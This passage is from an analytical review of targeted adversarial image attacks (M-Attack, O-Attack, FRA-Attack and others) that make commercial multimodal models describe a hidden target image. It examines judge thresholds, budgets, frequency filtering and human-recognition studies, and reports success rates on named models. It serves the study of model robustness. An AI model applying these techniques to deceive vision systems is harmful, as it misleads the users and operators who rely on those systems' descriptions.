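At a threshold of 0.3, every row below the first counts as success, and the success rate on GPT-4o is 86.8 per cent. The rate falls to 61.4 per cent at 0.5 and 5.6 per cent at 0.9. On Claude 3.5, it falls from 19.4 per cent at 0.3 to 5.5 per cent at 0.5, so most of the successes at 0.3 were thematic matches.

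The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical for every model and method in this test, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7. The judge evidently gave only a few distinct scores, probably the ones that mark the bands in its instructions. A small change to the threshold may therefore have no effect, or it may reclassify a quarter of the images. Whether a score exactly on the threshold counts also matters. M-Attack's developers count only scores above 0.3, and Nie and colleagues count only scores above 0.5.

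### Theme and detail

A model whose answer matches the target's theme must have received something that separates, say, food from boats. Many image properties, including overall colour and texture, could do this, so the surrogate and the victim model need not have much in common. Suppose 1,000 target images fell evenly into 30 themes. The right theme would leave about 33 candidates, whereas an answer about a family riding an elephant through a river would leave perhaps one. Matching the details therefore requires the two models to share more information about images than matching the theme does.

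A stricter keyword-matching threshold shows how much the models share, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the shared features are humanlike. A pattern that people can't read can still lead to an answer with every keyword if it moves the victim model's embedding close enough to the target's. Humanlike features might also fail the stricter threshold, since a person who made out only a blurred animal in the perturbation might get the theme right and the details wrong.

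A detailed answer can also make it seem that a perturbation conveyed more than it did. If the perturbation conveys only "elephant", the language model can add a jungle because elephants and jungles often occur together in text. The judge is given neither picture, so it cannot distinguish added details from transferred ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not mean every detail came from the target image.

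Under the instructions, the judge also must not penalize extra information unless it contradicts the other description, so an answer can count as a success even if it still describes much of the source image. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source image is a toy fire engine and the target image shows geese on water. Two models gave descriptions that combined elements of both images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported two Canada geese in front of a red and yellow floating platform, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite called the picture a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure.

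Zhao and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays make it unlikely that the theme came from the source image. They altered the X-rays but kept the usual everyday target images. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97 per cent of the images with GPT-4o, 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 and 83 per cent with Claude 3.7. For GPT-4o, 90 per cent also reached the loosest keyword level, compared with 6 per cent for AttackVLM. An X-ray contains little that could be mistaken for an everyday scene, so nearly all of these matches must come from the perturbation.

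Another kind of test is to ask models questions about the image. Nie and colleagues asked six models about the source images and gave partial credit for answers. The models averaged 60.7 per cent on unaltered images and 16.1 per cent on altered ones. The drop shows that the perturbations hide or displace the source content, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model detected the target. Omni-Attack (2026), by Hu and colleagues, also targets closed models' answers to open-ended questions about images.

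### Success on current models

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues reported that their method, O-Attack, had an average success rate of 77.1 per cent on ten models that they describe as frontier commercial systems, using a similarity score of 0.5 as the threshold for success. Rates ranged from 62.3 per cent on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7 per cent on a version of xAI's Grok. The average similarity score was 0.648, which the judge's instructions describe as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details.

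The paper describes four of the ten commercial models (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their internals, so they are not closed. The result changes little if we count only the four models that the paper names as proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, where the average is about 81 per cent.

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 had success rates of 60 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, 61 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the looser threshold of 0.3. The models' answers matched all keywords for 20, 16 and 48 per cent of the images respectively.

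| Method | Victim model | Images | Threshold | Success | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95% | 13% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 0.3 | 78% | 11% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0.3 | 29% | 3% |
| O-Attack | GPT 5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 77.2% | – |
| O-Attack | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 1,000 | 0.5 | 80.9% | – |
| O-Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 81.6% | – |
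| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 0.3 | 60% | 20% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 0.3 | 61% | 16% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 97% | 48% |

It is fairer to compare O-Attack's 77.2 per cent on GPT 5.4 with the 61.4 per cent that M-Attack reached at 0.5 than with M-Attack's 95 per cent on GPT-4o. The strongest evidence of detailed transfer is that nearly half of Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers contained every keyword.

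Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. When Zhao and colleagues reran the original M-Attack, it succeeded on 40 per cent of images with GPT-6 Astra and 85 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 2025, OpenAI's model had been much easier to fool than Anthropic's. A simple version of the humanlike account does not easily explain this reversal. If the perturbations worked through whatever features are needed to recognize an elephant, a model that recognizes elephants well should respond to them, and GPT-6 Astra presumably recognizes elephants at least as well as GPT-4o. However, a newer model may also have learned to disregard faint overlaid patterns, as a person would.

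More than one group has measured the effect. Nie and colleagues, who did not develop M-Attack or M-Attack-V2, tested both methods on their own images. At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack averaged 36.2 per cent on the ten models and M-Attack-V2 averaged 65.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues tested MPCAttack, a method published by another group in 2026 that adds two surrogates of other kinds to three CLIP encoders. It reached 48 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 98 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers rank the methods differently, and each finds that its own performs best overall, so their agreement that targeted transfer occurs is more reliable than any ranking.

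### The effect of the budget

All these rates use the customary budget of 16. Lower budgets reduce success, but by very different amounts.

| Method and victim model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
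| M-Attack-V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2, Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

O-Attack averaged 81.4 per cent on six of the ten models at the usual budget and 47.7 per cent at half that budget, a drop of about 34 percentage points. Its result fell from 79.7 to 25 per cent on Kimi K2.5 and from 77.2 to 52 per cent on GPT 5.4. The average similarity score also fell, from 0.673 to 0.484.

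At a budget of 4, no pixel value changes by more than about 1.6 per cent of its range. M-Attack-V2 is weak on most models at this level, though it still succeeds on more than half the images with Grok 4.7. A network can respond to a shape that is too faint for a person to see, so even this perturbation could contain an elephant that the network recognizes. In the toy detector, a quarter of the budget gives a quarter of the effect, whatever the matched pattern looks like. Success should therefore decline at lower budgets under every account of the effect.

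Perturbations at the usual budget are sometimes visible. Zhao and colleagues showed ten groups of participants 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 unaltered ones, and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. At a budget of 16, participants identified 42 per cent of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones. At 8, they identified 27.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent. Participants only had to notice a perturbation, so we can't tell from these results whether anyone recognized the target.

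### Judges, samples and changing models

Language models score both measures, and sometimes a model scores its own answers. GPT-4o matched the keywords in M-Attack's tests and was also a victim model. GPT-6.1 Sol has both roles in Zhao and colleagues' main tests. A model might rate two descriptions in its own style as more alike than they are. The rates on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are almost the same, so there is no sign of a large effect, but a comparison of two models cannot rule one out.

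Researchers have checked parts of the process. M-Attack's developers reviewed a fifth of the keyword outputs by hand. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to write keywords for 900 additional target images, then compared its keywords with human ones on the original 100. The two sets led to the same verdict in 92 per cent of cases at the loosest level, 87 at the middle level and 93 at the strictest. This agreement supports the choice of keywords more than the judge's decisions, because the same judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched both sets.

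The samples are often small. If the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of a rate measured on $n$ independent images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 60 per cent on 100 images, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. With 1,000 images, the margin shrinks to about 3 points either way. Zhao and colleagues' larger test gave 53 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 52 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol, somewhat below their headline figures. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o also fell in its larger test, from 95 to 86.8 per cent. On Claude 3.5, the older AnyAttack scored slightly higher than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3, with 21.1 per cent compared with 19.4 per cent.

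Reported rates vary by more than sampling error can explain. Zhao and colleagues report 76 per cent for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in one table and 58 per cent in another, under what appear to be the same settings. On GPT-6 Astra, the rate is 60 per cent in the main comparison and 68 per cent in the budget test. With 100 images, sampling error would rarely produce an 18-point gap even if the two tests had used different images. The models' answers vary between queries at the default settings, which may explain part of the gap. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

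Companies update the victim models behind a name, so a later test with the same images may give a different result. It can also be unclear which version was tested. Nie and colleagues' main results list Grok 4.3, but their list of exact model versions has only Grok 4.1 Fast. One of the model answers they print also looks misplaced. For a perturbation aimed at a marina, they report that Gemma 3 described an Asian street with buses and shop signs, which closely fits the target image of another example in the paper. They present this as a failed transfer, but it may be a recording error.

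AnyAttack shows the combined effect of these differences. The M-Attack paper reports a 42 per cent success rate for it on GPT-4o, whereas Nie and colleagues measured 2.3 per cent on GPT 5.4. The threshold probably accounts for most of the gap, because in the M-Attack paper's test on 1,000 images, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cut AnyAttack's rate on GPT-4o from 41.9 to 8.2 per cent. The rest could come from the newer model, other target images or how each group ran the method. The newer model alone is an unlikely explanation, since Zhao and colleagues still measured 22 per cent for AnyAttack on GPT-6 Astra, at the looser threshold and with 1,000 images.

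When a retested method scores close to zero, its perturbations may not transfer, or the retest may differ from the original in a way that lowers the score. Zhao and colleagues had to match each SSA-CWA image to its proper target because the published code reads files in its own order. An evaluation that overlooked this would score the images against the wrong targets. For another method, SGHA-Attack, they lacked some of the original reference images and used the official substitute. The attack's success rate stayed below 5 per cent on all six commercial models.

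## What successful and failed perturbations look like

Most perturbations from the early methods fail on commercial models, while many from the newer methods succeed. If the successful perturbations contain more of the target image than the failed ones, that would support the view that they work through humanlike features. However, researchers judge this from enlarged pictures of the perturbations, and how they prepare the pictures affects what a viewer sees.

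### Making a perturbation visible

At the usual budget of 16, the detail of the source image hides most of the changes, so researchers show the changes on their own and amplify them. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, which introduced M-Attack, multiplies the changes by 5 in its figures and raises the sharpness and saturation by a factor of 1.5.

Multiplication turns a change of 16 into one of 80, almost a third of the scale, but keeps the relative strengths of patterns the same. Sharpening and extra saturation alter them. A typical sharpening filter at this setting increases each pixel's difference from its surroundings by half, which strengthens contours relative to gradual shading. Extra saturation turns faint tints into coloured patches. People pick out objects partly by contours and colours, so both adjustments make a perturbation look more like a picture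 of something. The victim model receives the perturbation without this processing, added to a photograph.

Processing random noise in the same way would show how much the adjustments contribute, but the M-Attack paper doesn't include this control. Pixel-sized static would be a weak control because it would probably still look like static after processing. Random blotches with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the perturbation would be a stricter one. If viewers also saw animals in the blotches, an elephant's outline in the perturbation would be weaker evidence of humanlike features.

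How the researchers chose their examples also matters. If one perturbation in 20 contained a recognizable shape, a test on 1,000 images would supply 50 good illustrations. The M-Attack paper gives no rule for selecting its examples. Nie and colleagues present their three pairs as a case analysis and print the target images alongside the perturbations, so the viewer knows what to look for.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) show six pairs that they call representative, again without giving a selection rule. Their heatmaps show where one CLIP encoder's patch lists vary most across the image, not which pixels changed. In the target images, this variation concentrates on the main object, such as a fire hydrant or a kite. In the altered images, it moves away from the source's main object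 and towards the target's layout. That encoder is one of the surrogates, and FRA-Attack, the paper's method, is designed to make this variation resemble the target's. The heatmaps show that the optimization worked on the surrogate, but they are weak evidence about the victim model.

### Near-uniform values

M-Attack's developers examined failed perturbations from AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA. They found that the values were distributed almost uniformly, and concluded that the perturbations lacked structure and detail. In a uniform distribution, every change between −ε and ε is equally common, so the share of changes at or below a value $v$ is

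$$F(v)=\frac{v+\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

which is a straight line. The curve for the failed perturbations lay close to this line.

This distribution does not depend on where the changes are, so shuffling the pixels of a perturbation would destroy any elephant in it but leave the distribution the same. In the toy detector, the static and the elephant-shaped pattern both consist entirely of changes of +ε and −ε. A near-uniform distribution is therefore no evidence that a perturbation lacks structure.

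The paper's own averages also cast doubt on the contrast between failures and successes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changes distributed uniformly within the usual budget have an average absolute size of $\varepsilon/2\approx0.031$ and a root mean square, which gives more weight to large changes, of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}\approx0.036$.

| Perturbations | Average change | Root mean square | Success on GPT-4o |
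|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution (calculated) | 0.031 | 0.036 | – |
| AttackVLM | 0.036 | 0.041 | 2% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 0.060 | 9% |
| AnyAttack | 0.048 | 0.052 | 42% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 0.036 | 95% |

M-Attack, the most successful method in the table, also has the averages closest to those of a uniform distribution. SSA-CWA's are the furthest, because it uses nearly the whole budget almost everywhere. Two averages don't determine a distribution, though, and Nie and colleagues measured slightly higher values for M-Attack, 0.034 and 0.040. The averages also don't separate successes from failures. O-Attack's are 0.037 and 0.043, close to those of AttackVLM, which almost never transfers. When M-Attack's developers used a search that carries over part of each previous step, the root mean square rose to 0.046, but success on GPT-4o hardly changed, at 93 per cent.

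The developers also use "uniform" for changes that are spread evenly across the image. In their heatmaps, some perturbations are spread evenly, while those made with suitable crops are concentrated towards the middle because of the geometry of the crops. These heatmaps show how much each part of the image changed, but not what the change depicts. The toy detector's elephant changes every pixel by the full budget, so its heatmap would be a single flat colour that doesn't reveal the elephant. Random static confined to the centre would produce a bright spot even though it depicts nothing.

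All these comparisons are between different methods. Comparing M-Attack's own successes and failures would be more informative, because the method would be the same in both groups. The paper doesn't do this, but its success rates allow a related comparison between models. With the same settings for every model, 95 of the 100 altered images fooled GPT-4o and 26 fooled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at least 69 of the images fooled GPT-4o but not Claude. Visible details are evidently not sufficient for transfer to every model. They could still be necessary, or Claude might respond to them only when they are stronger.

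### Vague answers after failed attacks

M-Attack's developers also looked at what the models wrote when the older methods failed. Some answers were vague and used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The table shows what share of the answers to failed perturbations were vague in this way.

| Victim model | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 13% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 | 11% | 13% | 29% |
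| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 76% | 75% |

The text gives the share of vague answers as "around 20%", but the figures range from 6 to 76 per cent, with an unweighted average of 32 per cent. The share depends more on the victim model than on the method. Gemini's answers were vague in 45 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with at most 29 per cent for the other two models.

The developers conclude that the models detect something unusual but cannot interpret it consistently, which would mean that a failed perturbation contains target content too unclear to recognize. A simpler explanation is that the models are describing a damaged photograph. "Blurry" may be an accurate description of an image with a pattern laid over it, whether or not the pattern contains anything from the target. This explanation fits the results on GPT-4o and Claude, where the share of vague answers rises with the average size of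 the change, from AttackVLM to AnyAttack to SSA-CWA. On Gemini, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA produce about the same share of vague answers.

The table has no figures for unaltered images, so we can't tell how much of Gemini's high rate is its usual style. It also has none for M-Attack's failures. Those would be particularly useful because M-Attack's developers say its perturbations carry clear target details. If vague answers mean unclear content, they should be rare even when M-Attack fails.

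### What cropping and several encoders change

M-Attack's developers provide better evidence by removing or replacing one part of the attack at a time. They tested every combination of cropped and whole images. Matching whole images transferred worst, despite producing high similarity on the surrogates. Cropping the altered image restored most of the success. Cropping the target image had only a marginal effect, and the paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether it helped or hurt on Claude 3.5.

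Other random changes can replace the cropping if they move the image's content. Rotating or shifting the altered image in each round gave decent results. Random colour changes did not, succeeding far less often than cropping.

Success also fell when crops covered only 10 to 40 per cent of the image, from 95 to 57 per cent on GPT-4o, from 78 to 63 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and from 26 per cent to zero on Claude 3.5. Crops this small often don't overlap, and the developers conclude that successive rounds need to share some content. The models also seem to differ in what it takes to fool them. Small crops should favour local details over the target's overall layout, and more than half of the resulting images still fooled GPT-4o.

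Success and keyword matches fell by about 40 per cent when the attack used one surrogate instead of three. The developers argue that three encoders work better because they combine fine details from small patches with the overall shape from large ones.

These experiments can't show whether clearer target content or less overfitting raises success, because the results fit both explanations equally well. The changes that improve success are expected to make the visible target content clearer, but they also reduce overfitting, in which a perturbation suits the surrogate too closely to work on other models. Colour changes, which did not help, do not affect the perturbation's alignment with the surrogate's patches, so overfitting could explain that result too.

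Cropping the target matters less than we might expect if M-Attack worked mainly by adding local details from the target, since cropping presents those details separately. This favours overfitting as the explanation, but only weakly, because a whole target image also contains those details, and the developers used whole targets to make the perturbations in their main figure.

The same figure also shows fine details or overall shapes in perturbations made on a single encoder. When Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack with only one CLIP encoder, it succeeded on 2 per cent of images with GPT-5.4 and did no better on the Claude and Gemini models. With three encoders, the rates were 23 to 49 per cent. So perturbations can have some visible structure and still rarely transfer. However, the figure and the test come from different groups, and neither group measured how recognizable the target was. The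 target may be much clearer with three encoders.

### The contours in O-Attack's perturbations

Nie and colleagues compare O-Attack with AnyAttack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack on their three pairs. They judge that the older methods produce fragments or irregular fine patterns, while O-Attack produces cleaner contours and more coherent objects, even at a budget of 12. They take this as a sign that O-Attack captures the target's meaning rather than fitting low-level quirks of the surrogates.

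The O-Attack researchers judge M-Attack differently than its developers do. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* describes M-Attack's perturbations as having clear details, and those of AnyAttack and SSA-CWA as having only rough shapes. The O-Attack paper describes M-Attack's perturbations as fragmented. Both groups could be right, since each compares its own method with weaker ones, but then "clear" only means clearer than the other methods in the comparison. In both papers, the researchers were also judging their own method against others.

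The three methods with fragmented perturbations also differ greatly in success. On Nie and colleagues' ten commercial models, AnyAttack averaged 2.1 per cent, M-Attack 36.2 per cent and FOA-Attack 44 per cent. Coherence as they describe it does not explain these differences. Their comparison of perturbations leaves out M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, which came closest to O-Attack's success rate at about 65 per cent each. If coherent contours explain success, these two methods' perturbations should look nearly as coherent as O-Attack's.

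Unlike M-Attack, O-Attack uses captions as well as images, compares several late stages of each encoder, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search. Any of these differences might affect both the perturbations' appearance and their success. Average success on six of the models fell from 81.4 to 64.2 per cent without the captions' guidance, and to 71.2 per cent without the random switching. The perturbation figure does not include these reduced versions, so we don't know whether their contours also became less coherent.

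### Which spatial frequencies transfer

Spatial frequency measures how coarse or fine an image's structure is, without depending on a viewer's judgment. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies change slowly and contribute broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies change within a few pixels and contribute sharp edges and fine textures. When a wave pattern with a period of $P$ pixels moves sideways by one pixel, its correlation with the original pattern is $\cos(2\pi/P)$, which is 0.98 for a period of 32 pixels and −1 for a period of 2. Because cropping shifts the pattern, it indirectly favours low frequencies.

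Yuan and colleagues filter the frequencies directly. In each round, FRA-Attack splits the gradient into wave patterns and multiplies each by

$$\phi(d)=(1-d)^{1.5},$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. A pattern a tenth of the way up the scale keeps 85 per cent of its strength, and one halfway up keeps 35 per cent. They expect this to remove what is peculiar to the surrogate and preserve what transfers.

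The other part of FRA-Attack uses "frequency" in a different sense. It treats an encoder's list of patches as a sequence and compares the rapidly varying components of the altered image with those of the target. Yuan and colleagues associate these components with textures, edges and other fine content, but they include some of the coarsest features of the layout, because the sequence runs through the image row by row. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a difference between the left and right halves of the picture repeats every 14 places, which puts it at component 28, well above the cutoff of 10 for high frequencies. This part of the method is therefore not evidence that fine visual detail transfers.

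They tested the contribution of each component on 1,000 image pairs, with a similarity score above 0.5 as the criterion for success.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without the patch comparison | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

The filter added 5.5 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude. Yuan and colleagues' table shows a loss of 2.3 points on Gemini, although they describe the effect there as a marginal gain. Rates varied by 2 to 3 points between repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

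They also varied the exponent in the filter, using 100 pairs and six models. Average success was 62.8 per cent without the filter, rose to 69 per cent at an exponent of 1.5, and fell to 53.5 per cent at 3, which suppresses fine patterns more strongly. The peak is probably somewhat overstated, because they adopted the setting that scored best. The decline at 3 suggests that some of the finer structure helps transfer, since suppressing it further should do little harm if it only reflected the surrogate's peculiarities.

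The filter acts on the gradient, and later steps can restore fine detail. For example, the update keeps only the sign of each value, which turns a gradual change from positive to negative into a sharp edge. Filtering the finished image is therefore a more direct test of which frequencies the victim model responds to. Yuan and colleagues filtered 100 finished images to see whether simple processing would defeat the attack. The rates below for unprocessed images come from a separate test with the default settings.

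| Treatment of the altered image | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest | 59% | 83% | 63% |
| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

Cropping the edges did not reduce success, although it shifts and enlarges the perturbation. We would expect this from a search that selects patterns that survive cropping.

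The blur was very mild but had a much larger effect. In its usual digital form, a filter of this strength preserves 57 per cent of the contrast in stripes that alternate every pixel, 94 per cent in stripes with a period of 8 pixels, and 98 per cent in stripes with a period of 16. A large outline should therefore look almost the same after blurring, yet average success on the three models fell from 60 to 18 per cent. Halving the budget, which weakens coarse and fine patterns alike, reduced success to 28 per cent.

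Much of the effect thus seems to depend on structure only a few pixels wide. This suggests that the broad shapes people notice in an enlargement aren't enough to cause the error. The fine structure could still be meaningful to people, since sharp contours and the texture of fur are also fine structure. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, yet it had almost no effect. It removes weak fine patterns but can leave strong ones nearly intact, whereas blurring weakens them all, so the perturbations may depend on strong, fine patterns.

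## Whether people recognize the target and whether its details cause the error

Two tests can show more about the target details than a researcher's impression of a figure. In a recognition test, people who have not seen the target image look at the perturbation and name what they see. In a removal test, researchers erase the recognizable part of the perturbation, leave the rest unchanged and query the model again. Both tests are needed because people might recognize an elephant that has no effect on the model, and the model might respond to a region where people recognize nothing.

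Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, carried out both tests on image classifiers.

### Recognition by people and by a classifier

Menn and colleagues suspected that ordinary perturbations contain recognizable features that are hard to see for two reasons. A network's gradient is noisy, and each network has learned only some of the features that identify an object. Perturbations made on different networks should have unrelated noise but overlapping features, so averaging them should bring the features out. For an image $x$, the averaged perturbation is

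$$V(x)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}V_i\big(x+N_{ij}\big),$$

where $V_i$ is the perturbation computed on network $i$ and $N_{ij}$ is weak random noise, drawn afresh each time. With $m=270$ networks and $n=10$ noisy copies of the image per network, each result averages 2,700 perturbations. The researchers did this for 200 photographs from 20 classes, including great white shark, tree frog, teapot and pizza. The attacks were untargeted.

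Before showing people a perturbation, the researchers inverted it, so light became dark and dark became light, and adjusted its brightness and contrast to those of a typical photograph. A group of twelve people labelled each quarter of the perturbations, choosing from a list of the 20 classes. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest score in each group, the remaining participants chose the class of the original photograph in 80.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

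People saw only averaged perturbations from one attack, BIM, which, like M-Attack, takes repeated small steps. To compare averaged and single-network perturbations, Menn and colleagues used VGG-16, an older classifier that was not among the 270. It chose the right class for 56 per cent of the averaged BIM perturbations and 5.5 per cent of those made on a single network. For two other attacks, the corresponding figures were 38 per cent and about 5 per cent. People might have done better than VGG-16 on the single-network perturbations, since they did better on the averaged ones.

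Averaging also made the attack stronger. At a budget of about 5 on the scale of 0 to 255, four test networks correctly classified 81.8 per cent of the unaltered photographs but only 13.2 per cent of those with an averaged BIM perturbation. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 82 per cent.

Perturbations made using a single network reduced accuracy to zero on that network and to 63.3 per cent on the other three. They therefore transferred to some extent, even though VGG-16 could not classify the perturbations above chance. Menn and colleagues would attribute this to recognizable features hidden in noise, but features that people do not use would explain it equally well.

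### Removing the object region

For the removal test, Menn and colleagues used hand-labelled outlines of the objects in the photographs. They kept the part of each perturbation inside the outline and set the rest to zero, then did the reverse. The ranges in the table cover three attacks.

| Part of the averaged perturbation kept | Average accuracy of the four networks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
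| Background only | 60.6–69.0% |
| Object region only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Whole perturbation | 13.2–19.7% |

The object region had a much larger effect than the background, although it covered only about 45 per cent of the area. When the researchers repeated the test without the noisy copies and raised the budget to about 26, accuracy fell as low as 11.3 per cent with the object region but levelled off above 61 per cent with the background.

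Menn and colleagues conclude that human-identifiable features are critical to the attack. But they found it hard to define such features precisely, so they counted everything inside the outline as part of the feature. Their test therefore removes the whole region, including any patterns in it that people can't recognize.

Suppose the toy detector's weights are zero outside the outline of an elephant and have random signs inside it. The matched pattern is then static confined to that outline. Keeping only the object region preserves the whole effect, and keeping only the background preserves none, although the detector responds only to the static. The contour test shows that the effective changes lie mostly on the object, but we would expect that of a network that classifies objects, whatever features it uses.

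A stricter test would keep the object region but replace its contents, for example with the unreadable single-network perturbation at the same strength, or with the averaged perturbation after shuffling its pixels. If only the readable version fooled the networks, that would suggest that the content matters more than the location. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and Menn and colleagues state that their findings do not rule out other causes.

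### Masking and generation

Menn and colleagues distinguish two effects. In the masking effect, the perturbation resembles a negative of the object in the photograph, so adding it reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object. For example, if the toy detector has elephant-shaped weights, the best way to lower its score is to subtract a faint elephant. The researchers therefore inverted the perturbations before showing them to people. In the generation effect, the perturbation adds features of another class.

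The untargeted attacks typically produced masking, so the participants who reached 80.7 per cent accuracy were naming the object that the perturbation suppressed. The target details in M-Attack's perturbations would be a case of generation, for which the paper offers much less evidence.

Its two main examples are a Siamese cat altered towards a tiger and a hen altered towards a cock. The cat's fur turned more orange and its stripes became clearer, while the hen's crest grew larger and redder. The researchers amplified these perturbations and added them to the photographs for display. They report no recognition test or contour test for targeted attacks.

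Menn and colleagues chose closely related classes because distant ones gave inconclusive results. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, and different networks rely on different ones, so the features tend to cancel out when averaged across networks. Making a hen look more like a rooster requires a bigger crest whichever network is used. They suggest that the lack of a standard way to turn one class into another may also explain why targeted attacks transfer poorly.

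Another of their results counts against the by-product account's prediction that a different optimization changes the visible details, at least for masking. Averaged perturbations from different attacks were fairly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.64 in the object region, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for single-network perturbations. The masking effect also appeared with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of following gradients, though the researchers judged this by eye on at most 40 images. The visible content evidently came from something the networks shared rather than from one search procedure.

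### What carries over to commercial models

The study shows that a perturbation can look like noise but contain an object that becomes recognizable after averaging. M-Attack averages over several encoders and hundreds of crops during its search, so its perturbations are plausibly readable for a similar reason. The design of the study's two tests could also be used for M-Attack.

The percentages measure how well people recognize the source object in a perturbation meant to suppress it. They don't show whether people recognize the target in a perturbation meant to add it, which is the question for M-Attack. The test networks were also classifiers of the same general kind as the 270 networks used to make the perturbations, whereas a commercial multimodal model writes free text and may have a very different encoder.

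Readable details of the target may survive in M-Attack's perturbations even when the source and target have little in common. Cancellation between distant classes might keep an ostrich from acquiring readable elephant features, but M-Attack avoids part of this problem by aiming at a single photograph. There are fewer ways to match one picture of a snake than to make an image more like snakes in general, and M-Attack uses its surrogates together to optimize the same perturbation.

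Menn and colleagues also identified a cause of false recognition. Attacks usually clip pixel values to the permitted range, so where the source image is pure white, the perturbation can only darken it. The perturbation then contains a faint negative of the source image's brightest areas, whatever the attack was meant to add. The researchers left out clipping to avoid this. M-Attack includes it, so people shown its perturbations might recognize the source image. A recognition test on these perturbations should count answers that describe the source separately from answers that describe the target.

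### Noticing a change and naming the target

No published study appears to have tested whether people can name the target from an M-Attack-style perturbation. The available studies of attacks on commercial models test whether people notice that an image has been altered.

In another study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four methods. They told participants that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 that seemed most perturbed.

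| Method | Share of its images selected as perturbed |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack | 30% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |

Each person had to select 20 of the 40 images, all of which were perturbed, so these shares must average 50 per cent. They rank the methods but do not measure how often people would judge an image unaltered. The ranking suggests that attacks do not succeed because their changes are conspicuous, since M-Attack-V2 transfers far better than AnyAttack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a similar test of other attacks, in which eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They judged 91.5 per cent of clean images to be original, but only 11.5 to 57 per cent of altered ones, depending on the method.

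People can notice a strange texture without seeing an elephant in it, and an altered image may influence them even if they could not say what had changed. Studies of this influence usually offer a choice between two answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten classifiers to make perturbations with a budget of 32, twice the usual one, and showed people the altered images for about 63 milliseconds. They report that the perturbations influenced which class people chose.

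Such an influence could arise just because the perturbation covers up important parts of the photograph. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. Participants might see an aeroplane altered to make models label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Covering up parts of the aeroplane would give them no reason to prefer "dog".

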